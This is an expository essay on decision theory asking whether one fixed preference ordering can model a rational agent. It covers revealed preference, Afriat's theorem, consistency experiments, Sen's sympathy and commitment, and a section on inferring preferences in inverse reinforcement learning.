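# Can a Rational Agent Be Modelled by One Fixed Preference Ordering?

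## The instrumental model of reason and its single ranking

Economists and decision theorists usually model a rational agent as someone who ranks every option from best to worst and picks the highest-ranked one available. They take the ranking as given, so a collector of bottle tops can be as rational as a surgeon. The model is based on instrumental rationality, which Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes as taking the best means to the ends one desires. Consumer theory, game theory and the standard theory of choice under risk all rest on some version of this idea. Yet people often act from several motives at once, face options they cannot compare, and change what they want. It is an open question how much of such an agent one unchanging ranking can capture, and answering it requires a precise statement of the model.

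### Hume on reason and the passions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the instrumental view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argues that we reason to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover what causes what, but that neither kind of reasoning alone moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and would not care about the sum otherwise. Similarly, knowing that one thing causes another does not matter to someone who is indifferent to both. Hume concludes that the impulse to act comes from a passion (his word for any desire, aversion or emotion), and that reasoning only directs it.

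Hume then argues that reason cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back and reason supplies no impulses. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allows just two ways of calling a passion unreasonable: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it is not. Where no false belief is involved, a preference is not contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger.

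Thoma notes that scholars dispute whether Hume held the view named after him, and that decision theorists need not hold it. They can grant that reason also judges ends and leave that judgement to others.

Hume's text also contains no ranking. He ends by describing conflicts between calm and violent passions, whose outcome depends on the person's general character or present disposition. This doesn't require a person's passions to have a single order, let alone the same order every day. He even denies that it is contrary to reason to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. Because the single ranking was added later, it needs its own defence.

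### The modern version

In the version that economists use, an agent's options, beliefs, and preferences determine her choice. Nora, for example, has a free Saturday and could hike, see a film, visit her sister, or clean the flat. She ranks the hike first, the film and the visit equal second, and cleaning last. If the trains to the hills are running, she hikes. If they aren't, she sees the film or visits her sister. If she wrongly believes they aren't running, she stays in town even though she could have hiked.

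"Preference" covers more in this model than in conversation. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook treatment of the model, gives the example of Bonnie, who would like to go out with friends but keeps her promise to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out, whereas an economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay in. Preferences in this sense are total evaluations. The ranking already reflects every motive that bears on the choice, and the model leaves out how the agent arrived at it.

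The options need full descriptions for the same reason. People prefer coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon, so a ranking that left out the time of day would seem to reverse between morning and afternoon.

### Completeness and transitivity

The basic relation is weak preference. Nora weakly prefers *x* to *y*, written *x* ≽ *y*, when *x* is at least as preferred as *y*. The other two relations follow from it:

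- She strictly prefers *x* to *y* when *x* ≽ *y* holds and *y* ≽ *x* does not.
- She is indifferent between them when both hold.

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) suggest thinking of preferences as answers to a questionnaire in which a person says, for each pair of options, whether she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. Nora has four options, so she faces six questions, and her preferences are complete if she answers them all. If she is indifferent between two options, she can answer "equally desirable", but if she is unable to say, she leaves the question blank and her preferences are incomplete.

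Her preferences are transitive if *x* ≽ *z* whenever *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*. Since she ranks the hike above the film and the film above cleaning, she must rank the hike above cleaning. If she ranked cleaning above the hike, her preferences would form a cycle and none of the three options would rank highest. Preferences that are both complete and transitive form a preference ordering.

People's actual answers are often inconsistent. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions comparing nine holiday packages, and by April 2018 had about 1,300 responses. Only 15% of these contained no violations of transitivity, and the median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 triples. One triple included the same Paris weekend twice, with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called the two versions equally good, but a quarter of respondents gave answers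 about the three packages that could not all fit one ranking. The questionnaire is long and tiring by design, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people tend to revise such answers when someone points out the inconsistency. The results are therefore better evidence of how people answer a tiring questionnaire than of which answers they would stand by.

### From a ranking to numbers

A simple method turns any preference ordering over finitely many options into numbers. The lowest-ranked options get 1, the lowest-ranked of those that remain get 2, and so on until every option has a number. Cleaning gets 1, the film and the visit get 2, and the hike gets 3.

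The method requires a least preferred option at every stage, and completeness and transitivity guarantee one when there are finitely many options. If we start from any option and keep moving to a strictly worse one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an option we have already passed, so we must eventually stop. By completeness, every other option is at least as preferred as the one where we stop.

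The result is a utility function, which assigns a number *u*(*x*) to each option *x* so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≽ *y*. Conversely, only complete and transitive preferences can have such a function, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on numbers.

These numbers show only the order of Nora's preferences, so her hike, film, visit and cleaning could equally get 1000, 7, 7 and −40. Averaging the numbers is therefore meaningless. On the first set, an even chance of hiking or cleaning averages 2, the same as the film. On the second, it averages 480, far above the film's 7, even though Nora's preferences haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) also makes this point with an example.

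The word "utility" is misleading here because of its older meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists used to treat utility as a quantity of pleasure and derive preferences from it. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and his successors derived utility from preferences instead. In their sense of the word, the hike has a higher utility because Nora prefers it.

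### What risk adds

Suppose Nora's hike depends on the weather: if it rains, she will end up cleaning. Now planning a hike is a lottery, with hiking and cleaning as its prizes, and a mere order of the four options does not settle whether she should plan the hike or book the film. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what would settle it. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, and in textbook form it assumes the following:

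- Completeness and transitivity hold for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if two lotteries differ in a single prize, the agent ranks the lotteries as the agent ranks those two prizes.
- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as the one simple lottery with the same overall chances.

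If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, they can be represented by a utility function. The utility of each lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

This lets us measure how strongly Nora prefers one thing to another. We set cleaning at 0 and the hike at 1, and ask what chance of dry weather would make her indifferent between planning the hike and seeing the film. If the answer is three in four, the film's utility is 0.75. If it is one in ten, she barely prefers the film to cleaning. In the first case, we could instead assign 1, 4 and 5 to cleaning, the film and the hike, but the step from cleaning to the film would still be three times the step from the film to the hike.

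The numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Somebody else might share all of Nora's preferences, including those over lotteries, and still enjoy the hike much less than she does. The added conditions also go beyond what a plain ranking requires. Continuity implies that anyone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, must accept some gamble between the $100 and the torture in place of a sure $10. It is far from obvious that refusing every such gamble is irrational.

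### A ranking that no numbers fit

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic ordering, in which one feature decides the ranking and a second only breaks ties. Helen, a car buyer in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only when two cars are equally efficient. She can rank any two cars, and her preferences never form a cycle.

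Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a proof that no utility function can represent her preferences. Suppose that efficiency can take any real value, that each car is either slow or quick, and that a utility function does exist. At each level of efficiency, the quick car would get a higher number than the slow one, which leaves a gap between the two. The gaps for different levels would never overlap, because a slow car at any higher level of efficiency beats a quick car at a lower one. There would then be a separate gap on the number line for every real number. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions to fill them all, because the fractions can be put in a list, unlike the real numbers.

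The problem does not arise for a finite stock of cars, where the counting method above works. Economists exclude the infinite case with a further axiom, a version of continuity for goods rather than lotteries. Helen has a single ranking, but no gain in acceleration would make up for even the smallest loss of efficiency. An agent can therefore have a single ranking without a common scale on which a large enough gain in one thing she cares about can make up for a loss in any other.

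### One ranking, and the same ranking

The model assumes that preferences are one-dimensional, meaning that a single ranking captures them, and fixed, meaning that the ranking stays the same over time, across contexts, and whatever else is on offer. Either assumption can fail without the other. Nora could have a flawless ranking every Saturday but a different one each week. Her brother's preferences could stay the same for forty years, with him unable throughout to rank a life in the city against a life in the country.

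Economists have a practical reason for wanting fixed preferences. They explain a change in what people do by a change in what people can do, such as a rise in prices, and Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that this works only while preferences stay the same. One can apply the model afresh to each period, but it then can't explain the shift from one ranking to the next. The case for fixed preferences as a requirement of reason is much weaker, because it isn't irrational to come to like something new. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats stability mainly as a limit on where the theory applies.

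Neither assumption makes the agent selfish. Hume's examples include a man who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, and that man's preferences can be as consistent as a selfish person's. The agent also doesn't have to seek pleasure or calculate. Mongin takes up the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that a person who prefers the apple simply takes it, without further aiming to produce a sensation. People can choose in line with their preferences without consulting them, or even knowing what they are.

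### Thin and broad rationality

Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls theories of this kind thin. A thin theory of rationality requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent with one another, that the agent's desires be consistent with one another, and that both be consistent with the action. A broad theory also requires that the beliefs rest on good judgement and that the desires be the agent's own, but not that the beliefs be true or the desires morally good. A man who fails to get a job, for example, may promptly decide that he never wanted it. If his new preferences are consistent, a thin theory gives no grounds for calling him irrational, but under a broad theory his rationality also depends on how he formed them.

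Even thin rationality does not obviously require the single ranking. Mongin argues that completeness has nothing to do with consistency, since a person who has not ranked two options has not contradicted anything. He also separates consistency from choosing the best option. An agent who satisfices, in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, settles for an option that is good enough and still acts for reasons that fit the action.

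Thin theories face a difficulty too, because they are hard to keep thin. Suppose Jack prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. He can deny that he is inconsistent by insisting that "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" are different options. With enough relabelling of this sort, no set of preferences would violate transitivity. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out Jack's relabelling, but anyone who applies the rule must first decide what it is reasonable for Jack to care about.

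## Why theorists infer preferences from choices

Nobody can observe a preference ordering directly. We can watch Nora catch the train to the hills, or ask what she would have done in the rain, but we have to infer her ranking from this evidence. During the twentieth century, many economists came to regard choices as the best evidence of preferences, and some defined preferences in terms of choices.

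### From pleasure to purchases

Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure, which left economists with only the order of a person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen argued in 1934 for dropping quantities of utility, though they still took a preference to be a mental evaluation behind an action. Psychologists were meanwhile growing suspicious of mental states and trying to replace them with behavioural criteria. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do the same for preference. He wanted to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and to define preferences in terms of choice.

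An economist can record what a shopper buys, but not the pleasure she gets from it. If Samuelson's plan worked, the economist could learn from her receipts alone whether she has a preference ordering, and a good deal about what it is.

### The weak axiom

The plan requires Nora's choices to be consistent with one another. The condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses *x* from a set of options that includes *y*, then she never chooses *y* alone from any set that includes both. The word "alone" allows for ties, since she may pick either of two equally good options on different occasions. But if she hikes on a Saturday when she could have seen the film, she must not choose the film and rule out the hike when both are available, whatever else is on offer.

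*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a short proof that this is enough, provided we know what Nora would choose from every set of options. We write *xRy* when she chooses *x* from some set that contains *y*.

- *R* is complete, because if we offer her just *x* and *y* she has to choose at least one of them.
- *R* is transitive. Suppose *xRy* and *yRz*, and offer her all three. If *z* is among her choices, the axiom requires that *y* is too. If *y* is among them, so is *x*. She must choose something, so *x* is among her choices in every case, and therefore *xRz*.

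She then chooses from any set exactly the options that *R* ranks highest in that set. She acts as if she were following a preference ordering.

### Prices and Afriat's theorem

Real shoppers never face every possible set of options. An economist has only a finite list of purchases, along with the prices that determine what the shopper could have bought instead. If the shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she directly reveals that she weakly prefers the first. If the other would have cost less, and we assume she always likes having more, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on more of everything.

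Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. The two bundles cost:

| | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (bread 1, cheese 2) | 10 (her purchase) | 8 |
| Week 2 (bread 2, cheese 1) | 8 | 10 (her purchase) |

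In the first week a shopper buys the cheese-heavy bundle although the bread-heavy one is cheaper, and in the second week she buys the bread-heavy bundle although the cheese-heavy one is cheaper. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle she bought over the other, so together they violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Three purchases might reveal a preference for *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, without any two of the purchases conflicting. The proof above ruled out such cycles by offering Nora all three options at once, but economists can't count on finding a week when all three fit the shopper's budget. The generalised axiom of revealed preference therefore applies to chains. If a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from *x* to *y*, the shopper must never buy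 *y* when *x* would have cost strictly less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function gives each purchased bundle at least as high a number as anything else the shopper could have afforded. The bread and cheese purchases illustrate one half of the theorem. No such function fits them, because it would have to give the cheese-heavy bundle the higher number because of the first week and the lower number because of the second. The surprising half is that a suitable function exists whenever the axiom holds. The function must be strictly increasing because otherwise one that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

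We can't tell from a violation alone why it occurred. Our shopper may have misread the prices, or she may have had two good rankings, one for each week. She spends four-fifths of her money on cheese in the first week and four-fifths on bread in the second, as a cheese lover and a bread lover would. The axiom tests both whether she has a single ranking and whether it stays fixed. If she passes, we know only that a single fixed ranking could have produced her purchases.

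### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the generalised axiom to test 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an even chance. The rate at which they could trade points in one account for points in the other varied at random between rounds. Formally, each decision is a choice between two goods on a budget, with the accounts as the goods. At the end, the computer picked one round to pay out at €0.25 per point.

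Because people can only pass or fail the axiom, Choi and colleagues measured how far each person was from passing. Their score, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, depends on how much we have to shrink a person's budgets before all the violations disappear. Someone who satisfies the axiom scores 1. If we shrink the bread-and-cheese shopper's budgets from 10 to 8, neither purchase reveals a strict preference, so she scores 0.8. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, which corresponds to shrinking budgets by about 12%. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points below younger ones, and people on low incomes about 3 points below people on high incomes. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics.

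A person can score highly for consistency and still show poor judgement. Someone who always puts every point into the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, even though that account will often be the more expensive one and both are equally likely to pay out. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. A person who treats the two accounts alike should be just as consistent in the enlarged set, but the average score fell to 0.733.

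A score of 0.8 does not always mean that a person wastes 20% of her income, though researchers often read it that way. That reading happens to fit the bread and cheese example, where the shopper could have bought both bundles for 16 instead of 20 by swapping her two purchases. But in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) constructs another pair of purchases that also scores 0.8, even though a swap would save 35%. He also imagines two shoppers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between his, yet both score 0.8. The score is therefore a poor guide to how stable someone's preferences are.

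Later work makes it doubtful that the score measures a lasting trait. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, split each Dutch participant's decisions into two halves and compared the scores. Agreement was barely moderate, at 0.503 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across several datasets, they attribute the low reliability mainly to small differences between people, and less to measurement error.

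Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, then compared experimental choices with ordinary shopping. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones, and scored each customer's consistency both in the experiment and in two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The averages were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but the two scores were uncorrelated. In a separate experiment with 302 people, scores for gambles, for sharing money and for buying food had correlations of between 0.25 and 0.41. They also tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of their own spending pattern. Among the supermarket customers, 77% passed this test at the usual 5% level in the experiment, but only 23% did in their shopping.

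Most people, then, come fairly close to acting on a single ranking when they make one kind of choice in one sitting. The wealth result is harder to interpret. It may reflect a general ability to choose well, as Choi and colleagues argue, but such an ability should also affect people's weekly grocery shopping.

### Behaviour or state of mind

Suppose a participant scores 1. A preference ordering may guide her choices, or she may be following a simple rule that happens to satisfy the axiom, such as always ending up with equal amounts in both accounts. Choi and colleagues concede that in the second case the ordering we infer from her choices may not be her true one.

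Behaviourists hold that to prefer *x* is just to choose it in the right pattern, and that a utility function summarises this pattern, so there is no truer ordering behind the choices for a theorist to miss. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices, and that the choices are evidence of it.

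The behaviourist reading commits economists only to claims they can check, and it lets them apply the model without a theory of how people decide. But it also settles some seemingly open questions by definition. Nora's brother cannot rank life in the city against life in the country, but he has to live somewhere. If he lives in the city, a behaviourist must conclude that he prefers it or is indifferent, so preferences can never be incomplete. Preferences also cannot explain choices on this reading. If Nora's preference for hiking consists in her choosing to hike, we cannot explain why she hikes by saying that she prefers to.

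In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that economists also need to know people's preferences between things they cannot choose between. When Darcy proposes to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, he can choose whether to propose, but only she can choose whether to accept. To predict what he will do, a game theorist must also know that he would rather she accepted than refused. One could reply that Darcy *would* choose acceptance if it were up to him, but that would mean giving up what Samuelson set out to achieve, because nobody can observe a hypothetical choice.

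### Why choice alone cannot fix preference

Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion, and he could have waited for her to wake and eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet. The obvious explanation is that he prefers eloping but doesn't know that he can.

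A defender of revealed preference can insist that economists use "preference" as a technical term and that, in their sense, Romeo did prefer death. Hausman answers that economists don't use the word that way. When Donald Trump was elected, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed to close such prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to cite investors' beliefs about future returns and their preference for higher ones. Investors choose between shares, not directly between high and low returns.

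Johanna Thoma suggested in 2021 that economists could describe the options as the agent sees them. Romeo, who believes Juliet is dead, then chooses between death and a life without her, and his choice reveals his preference between those two. But the economist needs to know his beliefs before she can say what he chose. Hausman objects that choices described this way are no longer observable on their own. Thoma's proposal keeps the link between choice and preference, but gives up Samuelson's reason for wanting it, which was to infer preferences from observable behaviour alone.

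Theorists can infer an agent's beliefs and preferences together from her choices if they assume that she is rational. If Nora satisfies all the axioms for choice under risk, and her preferences don't change, then enough choices among gambles will determine both her utilities and the probabilities she assigns to events.

### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider the case where we don't know how rational the agent is. Their question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries to infer people's goals from their actions.

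They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann make her task as easy as possible by supposing that she already knows all of it. Suppose Nora's policy is to hike when it is dry and see a film when it rains. Each of these descriptions fits it perfectly:

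- Hiking in the dry and seeing a film in the rain have a reward of 1, everything else has 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The same two actions have a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and her planner picks the action with the *lowest* reward.
- Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner produces this policy whatever the rewards are.

In the first description Nora always gets what she wants. In the second she wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants, and in the third she wants nothing. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner.

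Armstrong and Mindermann show that looking for the simplest description that fits doesn't help to rule out the second one, which most people would reject as contrived. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program can turn a description into its opposite by reversing one sign in the reward function and another in the planner, so the two are about equally complex. All three descriptions above are also close to the minimum complexity, because any description that fits must contain enough information to generate Nora's policy, and these contain hardly anything more. A realistic account of her, with particular aims and biases, would probably be longer, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

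Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this last point and state it as a conjecture. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they would in all but quite odd languages.

To choose between the descriptions, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are premises about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. She cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People constantly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A strict behaviourist may think the three descriptions don't differ in anything real, but she cannot then say that a person chose badly by that person's own standards. The result concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how Nora's brain reaches its decisions might still weigh against the self-defeating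 description, though somebody would have to decide which process in the brain counts as wanting.

### The last apple

Sensible preferences can also produce choices that violate the weak axiom. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known examples in 1993. In one, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the bowl. She wants it but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore chooses nothing over an apple when there is one apple, and that same apple over nothing when there are two, although her views about apples and manners haven't changed.

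In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what she believes about her host. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone, because consistency depends on what the person is trying to do.

Theorists usually resolve this by describing the options more fully. The economist Kenneth Arrow required the description of an option to include "everything that matters to the agent". The guest cares about leaving an apple for someone else, so "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options. Her choices then fit a single fixed ranking, with taking an apple and leaving one at the top, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

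The repair suits a mentalist better than a behaviourist. By transitivity, the guest prefers taking an apple and leaving one to taking the last apple. But she can never choose between these options, because the apple in front of her either is the last or isn't. Her ranking therefore includes a preference that no direct choice could reveal.

### How far redescription can go

Without some limit on redescription, the model fits any choices. The relabelling that removed Jack's cycle can also remove any violation of the weak axiom. The axiom compares choices from two sets that share at least two options. If each option's description includes the set it comes from, no two sets share any options, so nobody can violate the axiom. The bread-and-cheese shopper could claim that cheese in the first week and cheese in the second are different goods, and she would then score 1. The same kind of relabelling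 would give every participant in every experiment a score of 1. Adding dates would also hide any change of taste.

Theorists can limit redescription by asking for independent evidence that the difference matters to the agent. If the guest cares about manners, she should also leave the last pear, and she should take the last apple when eating alone. If she does neither, we have reason to doubt the redescription. This test keeps the model open to refutation, but it uses her choices to support a claim about her motives, and Samuelson hoped to do without such claims.

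Broome's limit is stricter because the difference must make it rational to have a preference, not just matter to the agent. The guest passes this test if politeness is a good reason to leave the last apple. The shopper fails it if her two weeks differ only in date, though she would pass if she had cheese-loving guests in the first week.

Under Broome's rule, theorists can again count some behaviour as inconsistent, but only after someone has judged that manners are a reason to leave an apple and that the calendar date alone is no reason to prefer bread. Economists had hoped to avoid such judgements by taking the agent's ends as given.

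## Several motives behind one choice

The guest who leaves the last apple has two motives, appetite and good manners, and her choice shows only which one prevailed. A guest who disliked apples would also rank taking nothing above taking the last one. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that economists overlook such differences because they use one ranking for too many purposes.

### One ordering with four uses

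Sen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economists give a person one preference ordering and use it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done, and her actual choices.
2. One ordering can represent all four only if they agree about every pair of options.
3. They don't always agree, because people sometimes do what they think right at a cost to themselves.
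4. Therefore one ordering cannot represent all four.

Suppose the staff of a warehouse vote to strike. Dana, who works there, can go in to work, stay at home, or join the picket line. Going in would pay best. She would be happiest at home, away from managers and colleagues. She thinks she ought to picket, and she does. An economist who infers her ordering from her choice will correctly put picketing at the top. But if he also treats the ordering as a measure of her welfare, he will wrongly conclude that she was better off on the picket line than she would have been at home.

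A person whose choices fit one preference ordering is consistent, but Sen says such a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices.

The model doesn't require selfish preferences, so the first premise may look unfair. Sen traces the problem to defining utility by choices. On that definition, any consistent person maximises "her own utility", whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. This is harmless as long as "utility" means only a place in the ranking. But economists also call an outcome efficient when no change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off, and they usually judge who is better off by what people choose. Sen objects to judging welfare this way, and says his objection does not depend on how anyone defines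 rationality.

### Sympathy and commitment

The third premise requires cases in which people knowingly choose against their own welfare, but concern for others does not always lead people to do so. Sen therefore distinguished sympathy, in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare, from commitment, in which a person acts for a reason that does not depend on her own welfare. You feel sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, and you show commitment if the knowledge leaves you feeling no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

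Sen also tells a story about two boys, here called Adam and Ben, who find a large apple and a small one. Adam invites Ben to choose, and Ben takes the large apple. Adam complains that this is unfair. Ben asks which apple Adam would have taken, and Adam says the small one. Ben replies that Adam has nothing to complain about, because he got the apple he would have chosen. This reply would be good if Adam had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, since Ben's pleasure would then have made up for Adam's loss. Adam's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple from commitment, and would have minded getting less.

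Sympathy preserves the link between choice and welfare. If a friend's misery makes Dana miserable, she feels better when she helps him, and helping may be the best thing she can do for herself. Sen therefore called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense. Economists can model it by making one person's welfare depend partly on another's, as Gary Becker did in his work on altruism.

Commitment is harder to accommodate. Sen defined it in two ways, as Peacock explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (2019). On the narrower definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something that she believes will bring her less welfare than another available option. Someone who merely fails to foresee the consequences doesn't qualify. The wider definition also includes choices that happen to be best for the chooser, provided that this is not why she makes them. The test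 is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected it not to maximise her welfare. Dana may turn out to love the picket line, but she acted from commitment if she would also have gone in freezing rain with people she dislikes.

The narrower definition is awkward because it seems to let one act come from both sympathy and commitment. Someone might help a friend for the warm feeling it gives her, while passing up an evening she would have enjoyed even more. She acts for her own welfare but does not maximise it. Peacock concludes that a choice counts as committed because of the person's reason for it, not its expected effect on her welfare. A committed choice can raise her welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, so we cannot correct for commitment by assuming that committed people always choose what is worse for them. Once we know that Dana acted from commitment, we cannot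 infer from her choice whether it made her better or worse off.

A sceptic might say that Dana pickets only to avoid feeling guilty, which would make her choice self-interested. Isaac (1997) draws on two replies in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century clergyman and philosopher, argued that a desire does not become self-interested just because it is one's own. The philosopher David Schmidtz adds that if we get psychic rewards from helping others, we must already care about them. Likewise, Dana would feel no guilt about staying at home unless the strike mattered to her. This doesn't prove that she acted from commitment, since she might care about the strike only a little and picket mainly to avoid the guilt. We would have to know whether she would still picket if she expected to feel no guilt, and we cannot infer that from her choice alone.

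### Rankings of rankings

If one ordering is too few to model Dana, a list of four would still not show how she regards them. Sen proposed a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, which are rankings of the orderings themselves. For example, Dana might order the options one way by her pay and another way by her colleagues' interests, and judge that acting on the second ordering would be morally better.

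Sen applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves ten. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves twenty. A suspect who cares only about her own sentence does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Two such suspects therefore both confess and serve ten years each, although they would have served only two if both had stayed silent.

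Each suspect could have other rankings of the four outcomes. Three possibilities, from one suspect's point of view, are:

| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only I confess | Neither confesses | Both confess | Only the other confesses |
| Assurance | Neither confesses | Only I confess | Both confess | Only the other confesses |
| Other-regarding | Neither confesses | Only the other confesses | Only I confess | Both confess |

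With the assurance ranking, a suspect stays silent if she trusts the other to do so. With the other-regarding ranking, she stays silent whatever the other does. Sen's moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the selfish ranking last. If both suspects act as if they had the other-regarding ranking, they serve two years each. Even by their selfish rankings, this is better than the ten years each would serve if both confessed, so people can sometimes serve their own interests better by not acting on their selfish rankings.

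A meta-ranking need not be moral. Sen's other examples include people who wish they liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. Such people act on one preference ranking but would rather have a different one.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described a similar structure to explain free will. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that leads her to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One wants his craving not to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Both take the drug, so a ranking inferred from their actions would be the same.

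Frankfurt's volitions are about which of a person's desires should lead to action, whereas Sen's meta-rankings order complete preference rankings, including ones the person does not have. A person can act against either. The unwilling addict takes the drug, and a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma may put the other-regarding ranking first and still confess.

A game theorist may also object to Sen's account of the dilemma. If the suspects act on the other-regarding ranking, then that ranking represents their preferences, and they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Sen could answer that each suspect still has a selfish ranking, which describes her own interests even if she doesn't act on it. Sen and the game theorist disagree about which of a person's rankings should be called her "preference".

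### Hausman's single notion of preference

In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with Sen that choices do not define preferences, and that people's preferences are complex, often incomplete and dependent on context. But he argues that economists need only one notion of preference, and should study the many factors that determine preferences. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defends defining preferences as the evaluations named in the title, as in the case of Bonnie, who kept her promise to babysit.

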